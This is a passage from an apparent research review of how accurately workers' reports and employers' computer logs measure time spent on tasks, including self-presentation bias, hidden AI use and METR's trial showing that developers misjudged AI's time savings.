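- **Interruptions.** Because Barrero and colleagues assigned the work patterns at random, their experiment is good evidence that splitting up a task makes estimates worse. Hart and colleagues found only a weak relationship between pauses and overestimation, and it could have been due to chance.
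- **Dullness.** Participants' ratings of dullness helped to explain the effect of interruptions in the experiment, while heart rate and perceived exertion did not. Hart and colleagues cite earlier work showing that time seems longer when a task is not engaging. If that applies to a whole job, data entry would get too large a share of the week and absorbing analysis too small a share.
- **Length.** In a study of about 24,500 people that Hart and colleagues summarise, participants tended to overestimate periods shorter than 15 minutes and underestimate longer ones, up to 90 minutes. Errors of this kind would make time shares too even, as Claude's errors about software tasks would.
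- **Fixed times.** Cox, Brumby and Ahmetoglu (2020), in *Time Estimation Bias in Knowledge Work*, asked 20 academics in the morning what they planned to do and compared this with what they did. The academics judged meetings well, but allowed too little time for e-mail and coding and too much for writing and planning. These were forecasts, so they don't show that people would make the same mistakes when looking back.

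The programming students also exaggerated more on assignments that took less time, with a correlation of −0.46 between recorded time and the ratio of reported to recorded time. That correlation is partly arithmetic, for much the same reason that people who report long weeks seem to exaggerate. If a log misses some of a student's work, the recorded time is too short, which raises the ratio.

No study here separates the effects of these features well enough to correct the reported time for each task. Answering e-mail, for instance, is frequent, often interrupted and sometimes dull, and some of these features may raise the estimate while others lower it. Pulido and colleagues likewise find that the type of task, its true length, whether it is continuous and whether it has subtasks all seem to affect estimates, but that the studies differ too much to determine by how much.

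Averages can nevertheless be accurate when the categories are few and clear. *Calibration of Self-Reported Time Spent Sitting, Standing and Walking among Office Workers* compared reports from 98 people with sensor measurements, which showed that they sat for 70% of their working time, stood for 24% and walked for 6%. The average reports were within about two percentage points of each figure, although individual reports were often well off. This fits with an earlier review, *Reproducibility and validity of workers' self-reports of physical work demands* (2005), which found that questions about sitting and standing were among those that performed well. But this accuracy may not extend to reports of task time, because a job may have 20 tasks with unclear boundaries, and an office worker does most of them sitting down.

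Even for posture, the error can depend on the occupation. *The occupational sitting and physical activity questionnaire (OSPAQ)* found that workers in physically active jobs under-reported sitting, while those in sedentary jobs did not, possibly because sitting is a less regular part of active jobs and so harder to add up. If manual workers also forget scattered minutes of paperwork, their exposure scores will be too low relative to office workers' scores.

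Evidence about whole desk jobs is much scarcer than evidence about nursing, posture or phone use. *Subjective time estimates of work tasks by office workers* (Hartley, Brecht and colleagues, 1977) appeared before e-mail, spreadsheets and chat reached most offices, so error rates from that period would be a poor guide to office work now. To measure differential error in today's exposure scores, researchers would need both reports and records for every major task in a job, from enough workers to estimate an average error for each task. They would also need to repeat this in several occupations, because an error shared by all actuaries could misplace them relative to clerks even if it left the ranking of their own tasks intact.

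## What employers' computer logs record, and what they miss

For many desk jobs, employers already hold detailed records, because office software time-stamps much of what people do. These logs don't rely on memory. They can cover months, rather than the two days per person in the British public sector diaries, so they could capture an accountant's quarterly closing of the books. They also record the short, frequent tasks that O\*NET's scale undercounts. For instance, a call centre's phone system can record every call and its length.

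Computer logs could replace workers' reports of how they divide their time among tasks only if software can reliably identify tasks from clicks. This takes several steps, each with its own errors.

### From clicks to sessions

Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, in *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, describe a system that Google built to study its developers, of whom it had more than 30,000. It works as follows:

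1. The system collects events from dozens of tools, including e-mail, calendars, code editors and the program in which developers review each other's code. An event is a single use of a tool, such as opening a file. Jobs that computers run on a developer's behalf don't count as the developer's activity.
2. Many events carry an identifier, such as the number of the code change under review, which links them to a particular piece of work.
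3. Events form a session if they happen on the same day, no more than ten minutes apart, and have the same identifier or none at all. A session runs from its first event to its last.
4. The system sorts sessions into activities, such as coding, reviewing code or reading documentation, and adds up the time.

The total depends heavily on which events the software records. If a developer opens a page, reads it for eight minutes and goes to lunch, the log may contain only one event, and a session with one event is counted as zero minutes. When Google later added events for switching to and away from the code review tool, measured review activity rose by about two hours a week per engineer because the log captured more of it.

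### How long a pause counts as work

Every such system needs a rule for pauses, as the keystroke study of programming students did. Suppose an insurance clerk spends half an hour updating records, with a click every 30 seconds, and then half an hour reading a long claim. The reading consists of ten pauses of half a minute, five of two minutes and three of five minutes. The clerk then takes a 12-minute break with the claim still open. If the software ignores every gap longer than its cutoff, it records these times:

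| Idle cutoff | Updating records | Reading the claim | Reading as a share of recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 14% |
| 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 33% |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 42 minutes | 58% |

If AI could speed up only the reading, the exposure score for the same hour of work could range from 0.14 to 0.58. The ten-minute cutoff gives the right answer only because the clerk's break happened to be longer than the longest pause for reading. A short cutoff removes time mainly from tasks that involve reading and thinking, so it causes differential error, as faulty memory does.

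The length of pause that counts as inactivity varies widely. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, reviewed 102 studies of the software clinicians use to keep patients' records. Epic, one of the main suppliers, treats a gap of more than five seconds as inactivity. Its competitor Cerner allows 45 seconds, and also counts a minute as active if it contains enough typing, clicking or mouse movement. Researchers who wrote their own rules chose cutoffs between 30 seconds and five minutes. *Developers' Visuo-spatial Mental Model and Program Comprehension* (2023) treats programmers' pauses of up to ten minutes as time spent understanding the code. A four-minute pause would therefore count as work in that study but as inactivity in Epic's figures.

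Readers often can't tell which rule a study used. Of the 58 studies in the review that measured active use of the records system, 24 neither explained how they defined it nor cited an explanation. The keystroke study used probabilities instead of a single cutoff, but these came from data on students and might not apply to doctors or clerks.

### Checking health-record logs against observation

Only eight of the 102 studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed reported any validation of their measures. One of the eight, *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU* (Sinha, Stevens and colleagues, 2021), compared logs with screen recordings for 31 clinicians in a children's intensive care unit over 91 clinician-days. The logs were very accurate about how long people were logged in. The median was 61 minutes a day in the logs and 63 in the recordings, and the two measures had a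 correlation of 0.98. Close agreement is expected, because both sources capture the moments of logging in and out. It is also little evidence that logs can measure the share of time spent on each task, since a clinician can be logged in without working and the total doesn't separate one task from another.

The results for active time were much worse. With an idle cutoff of one minute, the logs gave a median of 10 active minutes a day, against 47 in the recordings. The true figure is probably between the two. The researchers who reviewed the recordings subtracted idle time only if it ended with the system locking the clinician out, which took five to 15 minutes, so they counted many shorter absences as activity.

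The shortfall also differed by job. For attending physicians, the senior doctors on the unit, the median active time in the logs was 13% of the median in the recordings. It was 27% for fellows (doctors in specialist training) and 41% for a group of hospital-based physicians and advanced practice providers such as nurse practitioners. Some of these groups are very small, and the last has only 11 clinician-days. But if the pattern is real, a single idle rule would understate senior doctors' computer work relative to their colleagues'.

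*Accuracy of Physician Electronic Health Record Usage Analytics using Clinical Test Cases* reports a test, by researchers at a mental health hospital in Toronto, of how accurately software logs measure time spent on separate activities. A research assistant followed ten scripted routines in a test copy of the hospital's software, pausing now and then as a doctor might. The assistant's own timings differed from the software supplier's figures by 9 to 60%, depending on the measure. Total time and time spent ordering treatment were within 20%, but the errors for writing notes and reviewing charts reached 57 to 60% on one of the three days. One cause was that the supplier's timers could count note-writing as time spent in another part of the chart if the note sat inside a larger page. Because one person performed all the routines, the test can't show how large the errors would be for real doctors,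 but it shows that total time can be roughly right while the division between tasks is badly wrong.

Logs are more accurate when a task has a clear beginning and end. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared log times with an observer's times for 101 clinic visits. For events such as the start of check-in or a nurse logging off, the average difference was a minute or less. That would be good enough to measure how long a visit takes, but not how a doctor divides the visit between talking, examining and typing.

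### Developers' logs and developers' diaries

To test Google's system, Jaspan and colleagues asked 25 engineers to keep a diary for a day and compared the diaries with the sessions in the logs. They measured agreement with a score called PABAK, which runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

| Activity | Agreement between logs and diaries (PABAK) |
|---|---|
| E-mail | 0.84 |
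| Reviewing code | 0.81 |
| Meetings (15 engineers only) | 0.74 |
| Reading documentation | 0.70 |
| Coding | 0.69 |
| Development work of any type | 0.45 |

When two sources record whether or not someone was doing an activity, a PABAK of 0.84 means that they agree 92% of the time, and 0.45 means about 73%. PABAK can be high for a rare activity even if the log never detects it. If an engineer spent 5% of the day on e-mail and the log missed all of it, the two sources would still agree 95% of the time, for a PABAK of 0.90. The scores are therefore good evidence that the logs can often identify what a developer is doing at a given moment, but weaker evidence that they correctly measure each activity's share of the day.

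Jaspan and colleagues examined the engineers whose logs and diaries agreed least. Some had used tools the system did not yet log, attended meetings it had no record of, or done several things at once. Others had forgotten to write tasks in their diaries, so the error may have been in the diary. The researchers judged the measures of coding, reviewing and reading acceptably accurate, but said the measure of development work in general needed refinement.

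Log measures that are checked against diaries still depend partly on workers' judgement, because a diary is a self-report. *Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow* (2023), another Google study, compared a log-based measure of focused work with diaries 480 times, under different settings. Testing the settings is sensible, but if researchers choose the cutoff that best matches the diaries, they also build the diaries' errors into the log measure.

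### E-mail, meetings and documents

Logs from office software can cover a wider range of workers. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between 2023 and 2024. A randomly chosen half got access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Microsoft's e-mail, meeting and document software. Before that, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on e-mail in Outlook and 5.2 hours in scheduled Teams meetings, and regular users of Word spent 1.6 hours a week in it. Someone who matched all three averages would have 18.5 hours of recorded work, less than half of a 40-hour week.

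The e-mail figure of 11.7 hours a week may be too high, because an e-mail session continues until 15 minutes pass without the worker opening a message. If somebody reads e-mail for a minute at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:20 and works on a spreadsheet in between, the software records 21 minutes of e-mail. The workers opened about 158 messages a week, which averages nearly four and a half minutes per message. Writing replies probably doesn't explain such a high average, because they replied to only about 14 conversations a week. The definitions also count time twice when a worker reads e-mail during a Teams meeting. Time shares have to sum to one, so researchers would need a rule for dividing such periods.

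Access to Copilot reduced e-mail time by an average of 1.3 hours a week. For workers who used it in at least half the weeks because they had access, Dillon and colleagues estimate a reduction of 3.6 hours, or 31%. Time in meetings and in Word did not change significantly. Access was randomly assigned, so errors that affect both groups equally cancel out, which makes this strong evidence that the assistant changed behaviour. But Copilot users also bunched their e-mail into fewer sessions. If the worker in the example dealt with the same messages between 9:00 and 9:03, recorded time would fall from 21 minutes to three without any message taking less time. This could account for some of the measured saving, although fewer interruptions would themselves be a benefit.

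The study can't show how workers in each occupation divide their time. Dillon and colleagues saw no content, so they couldn't tell whether an hour in Outlook was spent negotiating a sale or arranging lunch. Only some firms provided job titles or departments, and the researchers considered that group too small for a useful breakdown. They also excluded ten firms from the meeting results because those firms mainly used other companies' software for video calls, which would have made their workers appear to spend almost no time in meetings.

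### An application is not a task

Even a log that timed each program perfectly would not show what the person was using it for. Di Rosa, Mocci and D'Ambros, in *Visualizing Interaction Data Inside & Outside the IDE to Characterize Developer Productivity*, point out that a programmer who leaves the code editor to check the documentation is still on the same task. A log of the editor alone would count this as an interruption. Rule and colleagues describe a similar problem with measuring the time doctors spend on messages. Software suppliers count only the time on the inbox screens, although answering a patient often means checking test results elsewhere in the record. Some researchers instead count all the time between opening a message and replying, which would include any unrelated work.

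O\*NET tasks are even harder to recognise, because each one combines a basic activity with the purpose it serves in an occupation. Bick and colleagues make this point about logs from AI chat services, but it applies equally to employers' logs. A lawyer writing a document might be drafting a contract, while an engineer might be reporting test results. An actuary could use one spreadsheet for two or three of the tasks on O\*NET's list.

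Language models may be able to infer the purpose of computer activity from a fuller record of what was on the screen. The closest published work seems to be *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which turns recordings of people's computer activity into step-by-step workflows to compare people with AI agents doing the same work. It covers several kinds of computer-based work. To use this method to estimate the share of time workers spend on each task, researchers would have to record ordinary working weeks, match the steps to O\*NET tasks and check the matches with the workers.

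### Work that leaves no trace

Computer logs may not record conversation, thought or physical work. *Evolving with AI* (2026), which analyses two years of records from code editors, calls such data "complex and noisy" and warns that the amount of code people write does not capture debugging, design and collaboration. In other occupations, logs may miss most of the work.

These gaps would tend to raise exposure scores, because the tasks that computers log are often the ones that AI can speed up. The clinic receptionist from the first example spends 3.5 hours of a seven-hour day with patients, 2.1 on records and 1.4 on letters. The computer would log only the work on records and letters. Records would then make up 60% of the logged time and letters 40%, which gives an exposure score of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70, twice the true score of 0.35.

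Dividing the recorded time by the full seven hours would correct the score in this case, because AI can't help with greeting patients. It wouldn't work if the unrecorded time was spent on something AI could speed up, such as reading printed letters. It also requires knowing the length of the working day, which for salaried staff often comes from a contract or the worker's own report.

### Who is in the records, and who controls them

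Employers that collect good computer logs are not typical. Dillon and colleagues studied large companies that wanted to adopt Copilot early and chose which employees took part, mostly analysts, project managers and other professionals early or midway through their careers. *Measuring Time Clinicians Spend Using EHRs in the Inpatient Setting* found that 53% of American hospitals used data from their records systems to track how long clinicians spend on documentation. Among hospitals with software from the three largest suppliers, rural and independent ones were less likely to do so. In the review by Rule and colleagues, every study that relied solely on suppliers' own measures covered only physicians and advanced practice providers and left out ordinary nurses and medical assistants, many of whom also do a lot of documentation.

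Employees who know about the logging may change how they work. Sinha and colleagues see an advantage in stored screen recordings because no observer stands beside the clinician. But staff could still try to raise their active time if their bosses can read the log and judge them by it. Cerner's rule counts a minute as active if the mouse moves far enough, whether or not any work gets done, so staff could learn to keep the mouse moving, or avoid reading on paper. None of these studies compared people who knew about the logging with people who didn't, so they can't show how much difference this makes. Google doesn't use its data in performance evaluations, partly because research suggests that developers oppose such measures.

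Google's other privacy rules seem like reasonable protections for workers, but they remove much of the information that would connect an hour of e-mail to an O\*NET task. The system does not collect the content of e-mails, or details that would link an e-mail to a particular task, because people also use e-mail for private purposes. Google also deletes individual records after three years and does not report on individuals without their consent.

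Employers and software companies also decide what outsiders can see. Altemus's 2026 report for ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, covers the daily activity of 163,638 people, about 23 times as many as the Copilot study. But ActivTrak has a commercial interest in the results, and other researchers can't test different rules for idle time unless it shares its records. Microsoft's randomised study also concerned a Microsoft product, and three of its four authors worked for the company. According to Rule and colleagues, Cerner had compared its measures with direct observation of 337 clinicians but had not published the results by the time of their review.

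### Where telemetry could work

Telemetry is most promising for occupations where nearly all the work passes through one system that already labels each task. Call centre agents, telemarketers and insurance claims clerks are good candidates. A claims system, for instance, could record when a clerk opens and closes each claim. Researchers could then use logged durations in place of those that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to estimate with a language model, and check whether clerical jobs belong outside the 25 most exposed occupations.

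Software developers at companies with well-connected tools come next, although their logs miss informal discussions and design work away from the screen. For lawyers, actuaries and managers, logs could give approximate totals for e-mail and video meetings, but someone would still have to say what the time was for. One option is to show workers a timeline of their day when it ends and ask them to label it. They would then need to remember the purpose of each block but not its length.

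Computer logs reliably record when nurses document care, but they capture little of the care itself. For massage therapists, barbers and forest workers, logs would capture little beyond bookkeeping and other records. Researchers would still need observers or diaries to measure time use in these jobs, and they could not treat the accuracy of call-centre logs as evidence about these jobs.

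## Whether workers overstate tasks that make them look good

Where computer logs can't replace workers' answers, researchers depend on workers' candour as well as their memory. The stockroom managers in Senegal did not report most of the time they spent waiting for clients. Researchers can't tell from the timesheets whether the managers forgot the waiting, since little happened in it to remember, or didn't want to admit that they were idle for a third of the day.

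Workers may overstate tasks that make them look good because of what psychologists call social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that other people will approve of. This bias needs a different remedy from forgetting, because asking about yesterday instead of a typical week makes the answer easier to remember but doesn't remove the motive to exaggerate in order to look busy.

Workers answering task surveys have several reasons to make their jobs sound more impressive than they are. How they describe their work partly reflects their own worth, and employers use such descriptions to set pay, choose recruits and plan training. Walthery and Gershuny mention that some service workers treat busyness as a "badge of honour", which may contribute to overstated weekly hours. O\*NET promises anonymity, but its questionnaires reach workers through a contact person at their workplace, so some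 may wonder who else will read their answers.

Researchers can separate overstatement from faulty memory by changing something that affects how good an answer makes the worker look but not what the worker remembers, such as the wording of the question. They can also ask about tasks that don't exist, which nobody can remember doing.

### Tasks reworded as abilities

Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues (2004), in *Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis*, used both methods with clerical workers at a large US public organisation. They analysed answers from 431 full-time staff with over a year there. Half the staff, chosen at random, got a list of tasks, such as recording phone messages. The other half got the same list with "ability to" in front of each item. Everyone marked the items that were part of their job and rated how often each came up and how important it was.

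Workers accepted significantly more items as abilities than as tasks in 11 of the 12 areas of work. The difference averaged 0.8 items per area, about half a standard deviation, but varied a lot between areas, as these seven show.

| Area of work | Items on the list | Average number accepted as tasks | Average number accepted as abilities | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teamwork | 10 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 52% |
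| Preparing written materials | 7 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 30% |
| Filing | 4 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 26% |
| Typing and data entry | 11 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 16% |
| Record keeping | 7 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 13% |
| Providing information to others | 4 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 7% |
| Managing computer systems | 4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4% |

Poor memory can't explain the difference, because the lists were assigned at random. Morgeson and colleagues attribute it to self-presentation, since abilities sound more flattering than tasks and are harder to check. But the difference could also come from honest answers, because a typist who hasn't composed an original letter all year may still need to be able to write one. Morgeson and colleagues reply that the survey asked which abilities the job typically requires, but some respondents may not have read the instructions that closely.

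Their better reply is a second survey, of 36 supervisors and 12 trained job analysts, who rated the same clerical jobs and had less to gain from making those jobs look good. This group accepted about as many tasks as abilities, and the average difference across all the comparisons was only 0.06 standard deviations. With 48 people, the survey had only a 53% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect in any one comparison. But if the jobs really required more abilities than tasks, the supervisors and analysts should have noticed too.

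Average ratings can hide this kind of inflation. Suppose one clerk claims three tasks and gives each the top importance rating of 3. A colleague claims the same three as abilities, also rated 3, plus two marginal ones rated 1. The colleague claims more but has an average rating of 2.2 instead of 3. In the experiment, average frequency ratings were lower for abilities than for tasks. In O\*NET's data, inflation is therefore probably easier to see in the percentage of workers who call a task relevant than in the task's average importance. Many exposure scores also use that percentage to help determine which tasks count double.

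All the workers also rated a broad statement summing up each area. On a four-point scale, they rated these statements 0.21 points more frequent than the individual tasks. Some of this gap is expected, because a clerk who types letters on some days and meeting minutes on others prepares written materials more often than she does either task. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about surveys that ask only about general activities, such as the British survey, which lists 44 of them.

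The clerks had little to gain by exaggerating. The organisation had told them it was updating the information behind its job-related examinations, which would hardly affect people already in their jobs. Morgeson and colleagues expect more exaggeration when pay or grading depends on the answers, but they did not test this.

### Claiming to do tasks that don't exist

The clerical survey also included 14 invented items, such as using a computer for "fundamental analysis", which did not exist at the organisation. On average, workers claimed one of these items when the list described tasks and two when it described abilities.

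*Assessing the Validity of Job Ratings* reports a similar test of 177 correctional officers in a state prison system. The survey listed 68 tasks, including five that were not part of the job, and 45% of the officers said they performed at least one of those five. Even if each of them claimed only one, an average of 9% of all the officers surveyed would have claimed each false task.

A rate like that could distort the weight of a task that hardly anyone does. O\*NET doesn't plant false tasks, but its lists may include tasks that workers in an occupation no longer do. If a tenth of workers claimed to do such a task every day, Bouquet and Sheffi's method would assign it an average of 26 occurrences a year, slightly more than the 24 it assigns to a task that every worker does more than once a month.

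An officer who made a false claim may have been boasting, but may also have misread the item, taken it to mean some real duty, or ticked boxes without reading. The prison study tested one sign of boasting by having some officers answer anonymously and others give their names. Officers who wanted to impress their superiors should have claimed more when they gave their names, but the difference was not significant. If the groups were equal, each had only about 88 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. People may also exaggerate in order to think well of themselves, even when they answer anonymously.

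The type of question made a clearer difference. Officers who rated the time they spent on each task relative to their other tasks made significantly more false claims than those who rated the actual time. This is a problem for exposure research, which depends on comparing time across tasks. It may be safer to ask workers for hours and calculate the shares afterwards.

Removing everyone who claims to do an invented task may not improve the remaining data much. In *Evaluation of an index to detect inaccurate respondents*, Veres studied 474 workers in three jobs to see whether people who rate irrelevant tasks as important also rate real tasks less consistently. Among the mental health workers, the largest group, Veres found a difference on only one of two rating scales.

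### How far agreement between workers can reassure

If workers distorted their answers in different ways, they would disagree with each other. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) combined 299 estimates of agreement from 46 studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between different raters averaged 0.77 for specific tasks and 0.61 for broad activities such as supervising others. When the same people rated a job twice, usually some weeks apart, agreement was 0.68 for tasks and 0.73 for broad activities.

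These averages mix large surveys with small ones, and a group's average rating becomes steadier as the group grows. Dierdorff and Wilson adjusted for this with the Spearman-Brown formula. If *r* is the reliability of one person's ratings, the reliability of the average of *k* people is

R = k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With an *r* of 0.2, the average of five people has a reliability of 0.56 and the average of 25 people has a reliability of 0.86. After adjustments for the number of raters and the length of the questionnaire, repeat ratings were steadier for tasks than for broad activities. Agreement between raters was also higher for tasks, except in some of the smallest surveys. The adjusted figures also differed according to what people were rating. These are for 25 raters and 100 items:

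| What people rated about each task | Agreement between raters | Agreement between repeat ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Difficulty | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Frequency | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Time spent | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Ratings of time spent, which matter most for exposure scores, were the least reliable on both measures. Two people in the same occupation may divide their time differently, which would lower agreement between raters even if both reported accurately. But such differences can't explain why people also agreed less with their own earlier ratings of time, unless their work had changed since. The figures for time spent come from few studies and vary widely, so the exact values deserve little weight.

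Morgeson and colleagues point out that measures of agreement detect self-presentation only if some people do more of it than others. High agreement in workers' reports is therefore not evidence that the reports are honest.

It is more informative to compare workers' ratings with those of people who have less reason to flatter the job. *The Construct Validity of Task Inventory Ratings* (2000) compared workers with their supervisors in two jobs. Both groups rated tasks for time spent, importance, difficulty of learning and the seriousness of errors. Ratings from different scales and different groups agreed well on all four. This suggests that workers' ratings of time do not mainly reflect vanity, although supervisors are also giving opinions and may share the workers' misconceptions.

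### Whether the flattering tasks are the ones AI can do

Some researchers score occupations by the abilities they require instead of the tasks they involve. In the experiment with clerical staff, workers inflated abilities more than tasks, which seems to favour task-based scores. Dierdorff and Morgeson (2009), in *Effects of descriptor specificity and observability on incumbent work analysis ratings*, also support concrete questions. They analysed importance ratings by 47,137 workers in over 300 occupations and found that ratings depended more on the individual rater when the item was vague and hard to observe, such as a personality trait.

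However, this advantage is smaller for scores that use O\*NET, because trained analysts, not workers, rate the abilities. In the clerical study, supervisors and analysts showed no sign of inflating abilities. The argument for using tasks is stronger when a survey asks workers what abilities their jobs need.

Task-based scores could still be wrong if workers exaggerate some tasks more than others, and the effect on exposure depends on which tasks they exaggerate. The clinic receptionist from the first example has a true score of 0.35. Reporting one and a half times the true hours with patients would lower the score to 0.28, while exaggerating letter-writing by the same factor would raise it to 0.41.

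Nobody seems to have measured whether the tasks that workers overstate are the ones that AI can speed up, and the bias could raise or lower exposure scores. Analysis and skilled writing sound impressive, and AI can help with both, so exaggerating them would raise the scores. Leading a team and caring for patients also sound impressive, but AI can do less of that work, so exaggerating them would lower the scores. Workers may also understate data entry because it sounds dull, which would lower the scores too, since data entry is highly exposed.

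In the clerical experiment, changing the wording had the largest effect on teamwork, which AI can't easily take over, but the second largest of the seven effects above was on preparing written materials, which it can. These figures show how far workers overstate their abilities, though, and they may not overstate their time in the same way. Bhavsar's *The Relationship Between Conscientiousness, Work Attitudes, Job Performance, and Job Analysis Ratings*, which sampled 141 employees at a non-profit organisation, found that ratings of core tasks were unrelated to people's attitudes, conscientiousness or performance. Ratings of citizenship activities, such as helping colleagues, were somewhat related to them. If workers mainly inflate their helpfulness, exposure scores would be slightly too low.

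A simple wish to look good doesn't explain why the Australian nurses under-reported patient care and over-reported documentation, since care is presumably the part of nursing that most people admire. Perhaps paperwork felt longer because it was tedious, or perhaps the nurses wanted managers to know how much of it they had. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to vary who reads the answers and record the nurses' actual time.

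### Hiding AI use and showing it off

Workers also have reasons to misreport their use of AI. That doesn't change exposure scores directly, but researchers use reported AI use to check the scores, as Henseke and colleagues did with their British ones. If people in the more exposed jobs exaggerated their use, the scores would look more accurate than they are. If they hid it, the scores would look less accurate.

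Briefly's *Researchers asked almost 50,000 people how they use AI* describes a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 57% of employees admitted hiding their use of AI and presenting AI-generated content as their own. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites another survey in which 53% did not tell their employers. These workers did tell researchers, so their answers show that workers hide AI use from their bosses, but not necessarily from researchers. Hiding it from bosses would matter for a questionnaire that the boss might see.

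Employees who don't tell colleagues that they use AI may be right to expect a poor reaction. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports an experiment in which nearly 1,000 American knowledge workers rated an imaginary colleague. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. Atlassian sells workplace software, and people may treat a real colleague differently from an imaginary one. In the same research, about three-quarters of workers said they were open about using AI.

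Being watched can change what workers do as well as what they say. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers followed the recommendations less often when the person evaluating them could see how much they relied on AI, and they performed worse. They feared that relying on AI would make them seem unsure of their own judgement. An accurate log would have shown less AI use, but only because they were avoiding a tool that helped them.

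Some studies try to get around embarrassment by asking indirectly. *Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) asked 338 university students about their own use of AI and their peers' use. According to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*, about 60% said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The researchers attribute the gap to social desirability bias, and in a second survey students mentioned shame and the fear of seeming incompetent. But as KQED, a public broadcaster, points out, the students may have overestimated how much their peers use AI. The second survey can't settle this, because it asked students why the gap existed, not what they had done.

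A list experiment avoids guesses about other people. Researchers give one random group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them, so nobody has to admit to the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.6 and 1.9, the sensitive statement is true of about 30% of people. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found almost three times as much AI cheating as direct questions did. Ordinary AI use at work is usually less shameful than cheating, so the same multiple is unlikely to apply to employees.

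People can also misreport their use of AI without meaning to. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's accounts of how they used chatbots with the chat histories they donated. Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent kind of use, and participants tended to understate how often they asked for answers to subjective personal questions. Some may have been embarrassed, but they had little reason to hide anything because they were about to let researchers analyse the conversations. Many probably hadn't noticed their own habits.

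Workers may also not think of their AI use as something to disclose. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) analyses interviews conducted by Anthropic's Claude, in which some workers described using AI as efficiency rather than concealment when the finished product stayed the same. Someone who thinks this way might truthfully report writing a weekly summary but give the hours it took before AI did the drafting.

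In some workplaces, workers are under pressure to exaggerate their knowledge or use of AI. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports that 28% of 2,037 American workers surveyed by the software company WalkMe admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting, down from 45% a year earlier. In May, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a usage leaderboard. Anonymous surveys might reveal some of this exaggeration, but the company's logs would record the trivial tasks as genuine use.

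## Whether people can tell how much time AI saves them

Workers who are open about using AI may still be wrong about how much time it saves them. This matters for exposure scores because researchers usually label a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. They also use workers' estimates of time saved to check these labels and to forecast how much more an economy could produce.

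To estimate a saving, a worker has to compare two times:

time saved = time without AI − time with AI

To estimate how much time AI saved on a task, a worker has to remember how long the task took with AI and imagine how long it would have taken without it. A small error in either time can cause a large error in the difference. Suppose a clerk writes a letter in 30 minutes with a chatbot and would have needed 40 without it. If the clerk guesses 50 minutes instead of 40, the guess is 25% too high, but the estimated saving doubles from 10 minutes to 20. People's estimates of how long they spent on tasks they have actually done are often off by more than 25%.

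A worker does a particular task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody can observe how long it would have taken the other way. Researchers can estimate that time for a group, though, by randomly choosing which tasks people do with AI.

### A trial with software developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran such a trial at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. They paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had already worked on their project for five years. The trial ran from February to June 2025:

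1. The developers listed real pieces of work, such as faults to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. They completed 246 of these tasks, which took two hours on average.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for a task. They could for 136 tasks and could not for the other 110. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7.
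3. The developers usually recorded their screens, and after each task they reported how long it had taken, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.
4. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed the time they needed.

Beforehand, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts were wrong too, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

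The developers were wrong about how AI affected the time their tasks took, but they were much better at predicting which tasks would be long. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't.

The "actual" times are self-reports too. Errors that affect all tasks equally cancel out in the comparison, but an error that occurs only with AI would not. If AI made time seem to pass faster, the developers would have reported too little time for the AI tasks, and the true slowdown would be more than 19%. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown using other measures of time, so this problem is probably not severe.

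Under the halved-time rule, the developers' mistake would not have changed any labels, because a task counts as unexposed whether AI saves 20% of the time or adds 19%. A similar mistake would matter for a task near the threshold, such as one where a worker believes AI saves 60% of the time but it saves 40%. It would also matter for surveys that use the reported percentage directly, such as the British one in which public service workers moved a slider.

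### What changed with newer tools

The slowdown was measured in early 2025 and is weak evidence about AI now. A second trial began in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on over 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
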